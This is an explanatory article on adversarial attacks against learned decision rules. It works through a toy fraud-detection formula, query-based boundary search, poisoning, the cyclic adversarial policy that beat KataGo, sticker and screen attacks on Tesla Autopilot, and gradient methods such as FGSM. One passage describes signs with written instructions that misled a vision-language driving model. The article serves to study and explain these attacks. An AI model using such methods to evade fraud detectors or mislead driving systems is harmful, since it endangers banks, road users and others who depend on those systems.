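# How attackers exploit edge cases and misplaced confidence in learned decision rules

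## What a learned decision rule is and where an attacker can act on it

A learned decision rule maps inputs to decisions using parameters fitted to data instead of instructions written by a programmer. Spam filters, fraud detectors, face-recognition systems, game-playing networks and language models are learned rules or contain them. Like written rules, learned rules make mistakes. An attacker who understands how a rule generalises to inputs outside its training data can look for those mistakes and then cause them on purpose.

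An attacker can exploit a learned decision rule in two ways, which a single input can combine. In edge-case exploitation, the attacker finds inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in training, on which the rule fails in the attacker's favour, and reuses them. In confidence exploitation, the attacker makes the rule output a probability that misleads the people or systems relying on it.

Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, is older than the current generation of neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early examples to 1988 and to work in 2004 on fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters. Classifiers are vulnerable partly because classical design methods don't account for people who deliberately manipulate the input, as Biggio,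 Fumera and Roli (2017) point out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*.

### Written rules and fitted rules

A bank could write its fraud rule by hand, such as blocking any payment above 2,000 dollars from an account less than two years old. Whoever chose the two numbers can explain them and can change either one without changing the other. In the essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts this kind of program, a list of explicit instructions, with one whose behaviour is determined by the weights of a neural network. A typical network may have millions of weights, too many to set by hand. Instead, the programmer states a goal, such as agreement with a set of examples, and an optimisation procedure searches for weights that meet it.

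To fit a fraud rule, then, the bank collects past payments, each with a label (fraud or legitimate), picks the general form of a formula, and lets the procedure adjust the numbers until the output matches the labels as well as it can. The past payments are the training data. Suppose the result is

z = 2a − t − 1

where a is the amount in thousands of dollars and t is the age of the account in years. This rule is invented, and far smaller than anything a bank would run, but it has the standard form that Google's *Logistic regression* course page sets out: each feature times a learned weight, plus a constant, the bias. The total z is the logit, or log-odds. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability of fraud between 0 and 1:

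p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A payment of 3,000 dollars from a one-year-old account has a = 3 and t = 1, so z = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and p = 0.982, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of fraud. The sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches either.

If the bank blocks everything with p above 0.5, it blocks everything with z above 0. The points where z is exactly 0 form the decision boundary, which here is the straight line t = 2a − 1. The boundary is at 1,000 dollars for a one-year-old account and 3,000 dollars for a five-year-old account. Even in a rule this small, no one at the bank chose the numbers. The weight of 2, for example, means that each extra thousand dollars multiplies the odds of fraud by about 7.4.

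Rules with more than two possible answers compute one logit per answer and pass the logits through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs add up to 1. (With two answers and logits z and 0, softmax gives the sigmoid again.) The confidence of a rule is the probability it assigns to its own answer. At z = 4 the answer is "fraud" and at z = −4 it is "legitimate", both with confidence 0.982. This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers with confidence 0.982 are right 98.2% of the time. The agreement between confidence and actual accuracy, averaged over a stated distribution of inputs, is a separate property called calibration.

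The formula also produces an answer for any pair of numbers. A payment of 50,000 dollars from a thirty-year-old account gets z = 69 and a fraud probability of almost exactly 1, even if the training data contained no payment like it. Where there were no examples, the answer depends on the shape of the formula and on weights that the fitting procedure chose to match the labels of other payments.

### Average performance and worst-case performance

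Developers usually judge a rule by counting its mistakes on labelled examples held back from training. This measures only how well the rule generalises to new inputs drawn in the same way as its training examples. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter present this as a basic limitation of supervised learning, because the inputs a rule receives in use do not come from the distribution it was trained on.

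Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection even without an attacker. One of the four public datasets that Zeng, Bi and colleagues use to test detectors in *FraudBench* (2026) contains 0.17% fraud, so a rule that calls every payment legitimate would be 99.83% accurate and catch no fraud. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises against reporting accuracy, or any other single number, for a detection system. Better measures include recall, the share of frauds that the rule catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real frauds. But computing these on held-back data still averages over ordinary inputs, and Battista Biggio and colleagues conclude in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) that classical performance evaluation cannot reliably assess security for that reason.

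The difference is easy to write down. Let f(x) be the rule's decision on input x, let y be the correct answer, and let [f(x) ≠ y] equal 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker could submit in place of x without changing the correct answer, including x itself. Then

ordinary error = average over x of [f(x) ≠ y]

error under attack = average over x of the maximum, over all x′ in A(x), of [f(x′) ≠ y]

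The value on the second line can never be lower than the value on the first, and how much higher it is depends on A(x). The fraudulent payment at a = 3, t = 1 counts as a success for the bank on the first line. If the thief can pick the amount, A(x) includes a 900-dollar payment from the same account, with z = −0.2 and p = 0.45. The bank lets that payment through, so the same case counts as a failure on the second line.

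Detectors that perform equally well on ordinary data can differ widely in how well they resist attack. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) trained two fraud detectors, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a neural network, on simulated card payments, half of them fraudulent. On held-back data, both had accuracy of 0.89 and precision of 0.95, with recall of 0.82 for the forest and 0.81 for the network. The researchers then used a reinforcement-learning program to craft payments, rewarding it whenever one got through. The program could set the transaction's own fields but not those summarising the history of the customer and the payment terminal. Over 4,000 attempts, 28% got past the forest and 97% got past the network.

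A simpler attack, which just imitated genuine payments, produced a much smaller gap, succeeding 26% of the time against the forest and 33% against the network. So the network's weakness did not show in the test scores and showed only slightly under the simpler attack. The forest's 28% also needs some caution, because it comes from one attack with one set of settings, and a better attack could raise it.

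On a second dataset, of real European card payments, the neural detector had 93% accuracy and 0.90 recall. An attacker who controlled only a quarter of the fields still succeeded 96% of the time. But the data's publishers had scrambled the fields for anonymity, and the researchers chose the quarter at random, so nobody can tell whether a real thief could set those fields.

An attacker can break a promised error rate without changing the rule, because the rate depends on both the rule and its usual inputs. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, consider treating an acceptable rate of false alarms or missed cases as a security policy, and observe that an attacker can violate it by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who attacked a deployed product with full access to it, note in *Security and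 Machine Learning in the Real World* that the defender often cannot tell whether a run of odd inputs is an attack or something new and genuine.

### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing beyond the system's replies to queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are score-based if the attacker can see the rule's probabilities or logits, and decision-based if the attacker can see only its final answer.

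The fraud rule illustrates these levels of access. An attacker with the weights can set z to 0 and calculate, without any queries, that a one-year-old account can send just under 1,000 dollars. An attacker who sees probabilities can work out the weights. Each probability converts back into a logit, since z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so three suitable queries give three equations for the three unknown numbers in the formula. This is easy because the rule is tiny, but Spring and colleagues note that in special cases attackers can rebuild a much larger model through queries, to machine precision.

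An attacker who sees only the decisions can still find the limit by searching. If the limit for a one-year-old account is between 0 and 3,000 dollars, each query can halve that range, and ten queries locate the limit to within 3 dollars. A second search at a different account age fixes the whole boundary, because two points determine a line. The decisions don't reveal the scale of the logit, however. A rule with z = 20a − 10t − 10 blocks the same payments but gives far more extreme probabilities. An attacker who only wants a payment approved can ignore the scale, but it matters to one who wants to manipulate a confidence score.

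Real boundaries curve through hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which makes the search harder but still practical. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attacks that use more information are not always stronger. Suya, Suri and colleagues (*SoK*, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for systems that return scores for just the few likeliest answers, although many commercial services work that way. They adapted a leading score-based attack to this setting, and it beat the earlier method but did worse than an existing attack that uses no scores. This probably reflects where researchers have put their effort more than any limit on what the scores reveal.

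Some attackers cannot query the target before they strike. They can build a substitute model, design inputs that fool it, and hope those inputs also fool the target. Their success depends on how closely the two decision rules resemble each other, and so partly on what data the attacker holds. Lunghi and colleagues stress that in card fraud every query is itself an attack, since each trial is a real transaction and a failed one may get the card blocked. Their attack program worked under this restriction, and its only feedback was whether each payment went through. Against the neural detector on the simulated payments, it averaged 79% success over its first 300 attempts.

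Many real attackers don't need such tools. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people wore masks or held up pictures of other people.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can exploit the boundary only if they can move an input across it. Lunghi and colleagues divide the fields of a transaction into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but cannot change, and those the fraudster does not know. A thief with a stolen card number chooses the transaction amount a but cannot change the age t of the victim's account. If the account is one year old, the thief has to lower the amount from 3,000 dollars to under 1,000 to cross the boundary. If it is nine years old, z = 6 − 9 − 1 = −4, the probability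 of fraud is 0.018, and the 3,000-dollar transaction goes through unchanged.

Limiting the fields an attacker can change protects some rules more than others, depending on which fields each rule relies on. Zeng and colleagues measured this on neural detectors by counting valid flips, which are records whose predicted class an attack changed while the record stayed valid (a card cannot be part Visa and part Mastercard, for instance). The counts are averages over three training runs. On a dataset of online payments, an attack free to alter any field produced 93.7 valid flips, while one limited to the fields a fraudster could plausibly change produced 4.3. On a dataset of consumer loans, where the task was to predict default, the same restriction increased valid flips from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3.

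That rise happened because freezing the other fields stopped the attack from making records invalid. It did not reduce the total number of flips, valid or not, which works out at about 2,830 in both cases. Borrowers report their own income, loan amount and purpose, and the loan model relied on fields that they could change, whereas the payment model drew much of its signal from fields that only the platform controls.

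How the tester applies the constraints matters just as much. On the loan data, Zeng and colleagues also ran the attack without constraints and discarded the invalid records afterwards. This left only 3.7 flips, which would have made the model look almost safe. The researchers acknowledge that none of these counts reflects the amount of money involved. An attack that works by reducing a theft from 3,000 dollars to 900 counts as a full success, though the bank might consider it a partial victory.

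Most academic work has limited the attacker in another way, by allowing only small changes to an ordinary input, such as slight alterations to the pixels of a photograph. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this limit fits few real attackers, because most cannot make such fine adjustments and would have no reason to stop at them if they could. Spring and colleagues similarly point out that an intruder with permission to write to a computer file can normally change all of it. In the fraud example, the size of the change is also irrelevant, because the thief can set one field to any value and cannot alter the other at all.

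### Finished rules, corrupted training and ordinary bugs

In the attacks so far, the attacker varied the input while the weights stayed fixed, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion and place at the deployment stage. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who added enough large thefts labeled "legitimate" to the bank's records might lower the weight on the amount a from 2 to 1, and the fitted rule would then give a 3,000-dollar payment from a one-year-old account z = 1 instead of 4. Poisoning requires some control over the training data, the labels or the training process, which a thief with a stolen card does not have.

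A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug without changing the rule's weights. If the bank's program passed amounts to the rule in single dollars instead of thousands, the decisions would be absurd, but the fault would be in the program. Spring and colleagues describe a real case, a memory-handling error in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, which the existing system for reporting and fixing software flaws could handle like any other.

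In a working product, the line between flaws in the model and flaws in the surrounding code is less clear. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often arose from the way hand-written logic combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not fix them. Still, an attacker can exploit edge cases and misplaced confidence without poisoned data or a bug. The fraud rule gives the thief's 3,000-dollar payment from a nine-year-old account a 98.2% probability of being legitimate, even when nobody has tampered with its training records and the software around it has no bugs.

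## Edge cases: how a rare failure becomes a reliable attack

The fraud rule's confident answer about the nine-year-old account may rest on no evidence at all. Suppose the bank's training records fell into just two groups: frauds of about 3,000 dollars from one-year-old accounts, and legitimate payments of about 1,000 dollars from five-year-old accounts. The rule z = 2a − t − 1 separates them, with z = 4 for the frauds and z = −4 for the legitimate payments. But so does a rule that ignores the age of the account:

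z = 4a − 8

This rule gives the same two values, so nobody could tell the rules apart by testing them on records like these. But on a 3,000-dollar payment from a nine-year-old account, the original rule gives z = −4, or 98.2% confidence that the payment is legitimate, while the age-blind rule gives z = 4, or 98.2% confidence that it is fraud.

### What counts as an edge case

That payment is an edge case, meaning an input of a kind that was rare or absent in training, on which the rule's behaviour was hardly constrained. A payment of exactly 2,900 dollars from an account 1.1 years old is not an edge case, even if the bank has never seen one, because nearby frauds constrain the two rules to give similar scores, z = 3.7 and z = 3.6. An edge case is also not necessarily an error. One of the two rules is right about the nine-year-old account, though only by luck. The attacker wants edge cases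 that the rule gets wrong.

Some edge cases are valid inputs that will eventually occur in ordinary use, but too rarely for the training data to cover them well. A flooded lane on a fast road is a plausible example. Waymo robotaxis might slow down for such a lane but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

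Other edge cases are unseen combinations of familiar features. The bank has seen plenty of 3,000-dollar payments and may have plenty of nine-year-old accounts, but it hasn't seen the two together. Collecting more data can't eliminate these cases, because twenty features with ten common values each have 10^20 combinations, and any dataset will be missing nearly all of them.

Finally, an input can be far from all the training data, like the 50,000-dollar payment from a thirty-year-old account. Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese company Tencent, gives a physical example in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team showed a computer-generated texture on a television in front of a Tesla, and the car's camera-based rain detector switched on the wipers.

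These kinds of edge case overlap, but a defender has to handle them differently. A system could reject inputs that are far from all its training data. That won't work for a flooded road, because the car still has to respond to it. An odd combination of normal values will get past a system that checks each field separately.

### Why equally accurate rules disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data. The fraud example is underspecified because two groups of payments cannot determine three unknown numbers. A neural network with more parameters than training examples has the same problem on a larger scale. The rule that training returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as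 the random starting values of the weights.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On ordinary test photos, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photos barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

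When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so ordinary training constrained that behaviour fairly well. The copies also disagreed about undamaged photos, especially when the scenes were unusual. An average pair of copies gave different answers for 24.5% of ordinary photos of 113 kinds of object, and for 50.9% of photos showing the same kinds of object in unfamiliar settings and positions.

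The confidence scores can diverge too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random initialisation. The two versions they compared had nearly identical calibration for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration for a fifth type that was not in the training data.

None of these tests involved an attacker, but D'Amour and colleagues also calculated the effect of deliberately chosen inputs on a simplified neural network that they could analyse mathematically. They worked out a small constant shift, added to every input, that exploited one network's particular random weights. The shift roughly tripled that network's error but hardly affected other networks that were just as accurate but had different random weights.

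Real systems are more complicated than this model, so the factor of three does not apply to them directly. The result does explain why access to the target is so valuable. An attacker who knows only that a rule is 76% accurate can't tell which way to push it, but querying that particular rule or running a copy of it lets the attacker search for the direction in which it is weak.

### From one in a million to every attempt

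Suppose a rule fails on one ordinary input in a million and receives 10,000 inputs a day. It will fail on average once every 100 days, and it has a 37% chance of going 100 days without a failure, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37. A developer who tests the rule on a million held-back inputs has the same 37% chance of seeing no failure, and would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

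An attacker who has found one of the failing inputs can submit it again. As long as the rule stays the same and the attacker can reproduce the input, it will fail every time. In general, with n inputs a day, an ordinary failure rate p, a share q of inputs that come from attackers, and a success rate s for the attack,

failures per day = n × [(1 − q) × p + q × s]

If attackers send just 10 of the 10,000 daily inputs and always succeed, the rule fails about 10 times a day instead of once in 100 days. The ordinary failure rate p has almost no effect on this total. It still affects how hard a failing input is to find, but the attacker has to find it only once.

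Finding a one-in-a-million failure by blind guessing would take a million attempts on average, but feedback makes the search much shorter. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, and someone who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 500,000 tries on average. If each dial clicked at its correct digit, 60 tries would always be enough. A confidence score can help an attacker in the same way, by showing which failed attempts came closer.

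Tencent Keen Security Lab used feedback of this kind on the Tesla rain detector before the television test. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers had access to the car's computer, so they could feed in altered images and read the score. Each trial took at least a second, which ruled out several standard attacks that need huge numbers of queries. Instead, they started with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly adjusted them towards whatever had scored highest so far. Changes that a person could hardly see raised the score for a dry windscreen from 0.0113 to 0.8204.

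### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In the best-documented search for an edge case, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). In Go, two players place stones on a grid, enclose territory and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of its chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

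Self-play should make a program hard to exploit, because throughout training it faces an opponent that punishes its mistakes. The researchers chose KataGo partly for that reason. They gave themselves gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, which stayed frozen throughout the attack. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

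They then trained a second program, the adversary, in games against the frozen KataGo. The adversary also used a tree search, which worked in roughly the usual way on the adversary's turns but drew moves from KataGo's actual network on KataGo's turns. It was therefore planning against this particular opponent, including its mistakes, rather than against a generally good player. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

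An adversary starting from random weights would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo and learned little from the losses. So the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. After it reached the final version, they gradually let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 visits per move. They also patched KataGo against a simpler attack they had already found, which made KataGo pass too early, so the adversary had to find another weakness.

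The adversary found a weakness in how KataGo handles groups of stones that form a ring. It first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds that group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, the adversary placed the small group around move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

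| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, since a 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Still, KataGo lost most of the games at ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

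KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave almost no warning of a loss. In the game above, the estimate was over 90% before move 10. In the games KataGo lost, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and it often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung wildly between winning and losing before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates of the same games changed more slowly and were less extreme.

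The adversary is bad at Go. It played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. This circle is the main evidence that the attack exploits a specific weakness in KataGo. If the adversary were simply a stronger player, it would have beaten the novice too.

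The scores fit this explanation. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives away most of the board to make one capture, so it loses badly if the capture fails.

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it judge ring-shaped groups badly and that such groups are normally very rare. They are still valid inputs. Playing strangely was not enough to find them. The researchers tried random moves, moves along the edge, a spiral and mirrored copies of KataGo's moves, and none of these worked well against the patched program.

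The search took a lot of computing power, but only 14% as much as training KataGo. It used about 1.01 million games, against 56.6 million for KataGo. The share of computing power is larger than the share of games because KataGo searched deeply in the later games, so each took more computation. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

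Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing.

Humans transferred the attack far better than the adversary did. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. A person can learn the idea of the trap and adapt the moves to the opponent, which the adversary could not do.

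Underspecification doesn't fully explain why so many programs share the weakness. If ring-shaped groups were a problem only because of KataGo's random seed, most other programs should have been safe. The programs probably share the weakness because they have similar designs and learned from similar games, in which rings hardly ever appeared. An attacker may therefore find weaknesses that are specific to one trained rule or common to a whole family of them. If a weakness is common to a family, the attacker can practise on a public program and then attack a closed one.

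### Road stickers and driving systems

The physical world is harder to control than a Go board. In its 2019 study, Tencent Keen Security Lab tested the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab found that Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane, relied entirely on camera images at the time.

The researchers first tried to hide a real lane marking, but they succeeded only with patches around the line that a driver would probably notice. They suspected that the line was hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

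Creating a false lane was much easier. The researchers put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, and the car treated them as a continuation of its right-hand lane line and steered across the intersection into the oncoming lane. If the lab's guess about the training data is right, the stickers were an edge case, because the data constrained the network's response to missing lines but not to stray marks that resemble a line.

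The test shows that such an attack was possible on one car with one software version, in good weather. Tencent Keen Security Lab gave no success rate. In a statement that the lab published with its summary, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. That defence is reasonable for a driver-assistance system with an attentive driver, but it doesn't apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

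Later work has found attacks on complete driving systems less reliable than attacks on their parts. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published sign attacks on commercial cars. Some worked 100% of the time against a particular function, but overall success was much lower than in earlier laboratory results. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so hiding the sign for part of the car's approach has little effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which an attack made a detector miss more than 70% of objects without affecting the driving. Tracking and planning can compensate for the detector's mistakes.

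Newer designs often use a single learned planner that goes from camera images to a path, which leaves fewer separate stages to catch an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test patches on such planners. Each patch was universal, so the attacker did not have to design a new one for every scene. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In one recorded drive, the patches raised the risk of frontal collisions but never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. These figures measure dangerous plans rather than crashes, because recorded drives can't show how the car and the surrounding traffic would have reacted.

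Driverless cars also meet edge cases when no attacker is involved. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo robotaxis drove past warning signs into freeway construction zones near Phoenix once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Twelve of these thirteen incidents happened on two days. Cars with the same software met the same roadworks and made the same mistake, much as they would if an attacker had put out the cones. The reports don't include the number of other Waymo cars that passed the same places safely.

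It is also unclear how far learned rules were to blame. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo says its cars did detect the flooded lanes, so in that case the mistake was in how they responded.

### Whether better systems run out of edge cases

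As systems improve, they should fail on fewer inputs, but attackers may still find useful ones. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image tests on a larger model that had learned from far more photos. Its accuracy on heavily pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Pairs of copies of the larger model disagreed on 25.3% of the unusual photos, compared with 50.9% for ResNet-50.

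More search also helped KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an older version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a correct move in eight of them.

The gains were uneven, however. On low-contrast images, copies of the larger model were more accurate on average than the ResNet-50 copies but varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against 0.8. The fully trained KataGo adversary learned to set traps that were harder to see in advance. The researchers took five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

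Waymo's cars also perform well on average but fail in particular situations. They have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to company figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Yet NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.

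Waymo had updated the software across its fleet by November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the reported incidents had come after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. This is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't prove that the update made no difference. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways over the construction-zone incidents, and the company recalled its cars again over closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The cars may be much safer than people overall and still fail repeatedly in a situation that most human drivers handle.

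New abilities can also bring new edge cases. Some driving systems now use vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes them as promising in unexpected situations but considers how well they resist printed patches a major concern. These models can also be misled by written instructions, a weakness that an older system that can't read would not have. The Decoder reported on tests in which Burbano and colleagues placed signs with such instructions in the scene. One model that normally braked for pedestrians began a dangerous turn when it saw a sign with an instruction to turn, even though it still recognised the people in the road.

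Making failures rarer can also reduce accidents far more than it slows an attacker who gets useful feedback. Suppose a better rule fails on one input in a billion instead of one in a million. At 10,000 inputs a day, the expected wait for an accidental failure grows from 100 days to about 274 years. An attacker guessing blindly would also need a thousand times as many attempts, but one with ideal feedback, where each answer halves the remaining possibilities, would need only 30 steps instead of 20. Real feedback is much less informative, and the million games against KataGo took a lot of computation.

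So greater capability protects a system against deliberate attack mainly insofar as it makes failures harder to find. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Some future system may also have so few failures, and give so little feedback about them, that finding one isn't worth the effort. A low average error rate can't show that a system has reached that point, because it doesn't measure how hard the failures are to find.

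## How these attacks relate to adversarial examples

Some inputs that make a learned rule fail look ordinary. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes people could hardly see in a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. In one case that Communications of the ACM describes, a network classified an altered picture of a yellow school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The term has a narrow and a broad sense, and many edge-case attacks fit only the broad one.

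### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example starts from an ordinary input x. The attacker looks for another input x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is a small limit. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use this definition. Distance can mean the largest change to any one feature, the straight-line distance, or the number of features changed. An input can be within the limit on one measure and far outside it on another.

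A change of label is not always an error. The fraud rule blocks a payment of 1,001 dollars from a one-year-old account and allows one of 999 dollars, but even a perfect rule has to change its label at some point. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, avoid this problem by comparing f(x′) with the true class of x. This comparison works only if a change of size ε never alters the true class, which is safe to assume for faint noise on a photograph but not for every kind of input.

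In the broad sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone deliberately built to make a rule err. It does not have to start from an existing input or stay within a set distance of one. In Tencent's attacks on the Tesla rain detector, the faint noise met the narrow definition, but the texture on the television met only the broad one because it was not a slightly altered view of a road. A thief's 3,000-dollar payment from a nine-year-old account only loosely fits even the broad definition, because the thief selected an input without altering anything.

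### How small changes add up

A rule with many features can be fragile even if no single feature matters much. Take a linear rule with n features, where the logit is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε does the most damage by raising every feature with a positive weight by ε and lowering every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the logit the same way, and the total shift is

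ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight. With 10,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and a change of 0.01 to each feature, the logit moves by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. That is enough to take it from −2.5 to 2.5, and the probability from 7.6% to 92.4%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the changes cancel out when a coin flip decides the direction of each one. With equal absolute weights, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or 0.05, which is a hundred times smaller than the adversarial shift. A developer could therefore test the rule on noisy inputs for a long time without noticing the weakness. The number of features also matters. The fraud rule has two features, with absolute weights of 2 and 1, so changing each by 0.01 moves its logit by only 0.03.

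Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear rule that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. People can see a change that large, but they can still read the digits. The researchers also changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave for a photograph, using a shift about as small as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

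### Gradient search

Near any given input, a neural network's gradient can roughly stand in for the fixed per-feature weights that the network lacks. The gradient lists how fast the network's loss, a measure of its error, rises as each feature increases. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, computes the whole list at once. In the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the attacker moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, again with shifts of a quarter of the range, one such step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

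The gradient is accurate only close to the input, because the slope changes from place to place. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the input beyond ε, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Both methods need the network's weights. An attacker without them can estimate slopes from repeated queries, or craft the input on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target.

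### Transfer between models

Attacks often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change computed for one network could also fool another trained on a different subset of the data. An attacker may not need a separate change for each input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes barely visible patterns, each of which made a network misclassify most photographs and also worked on other networks.

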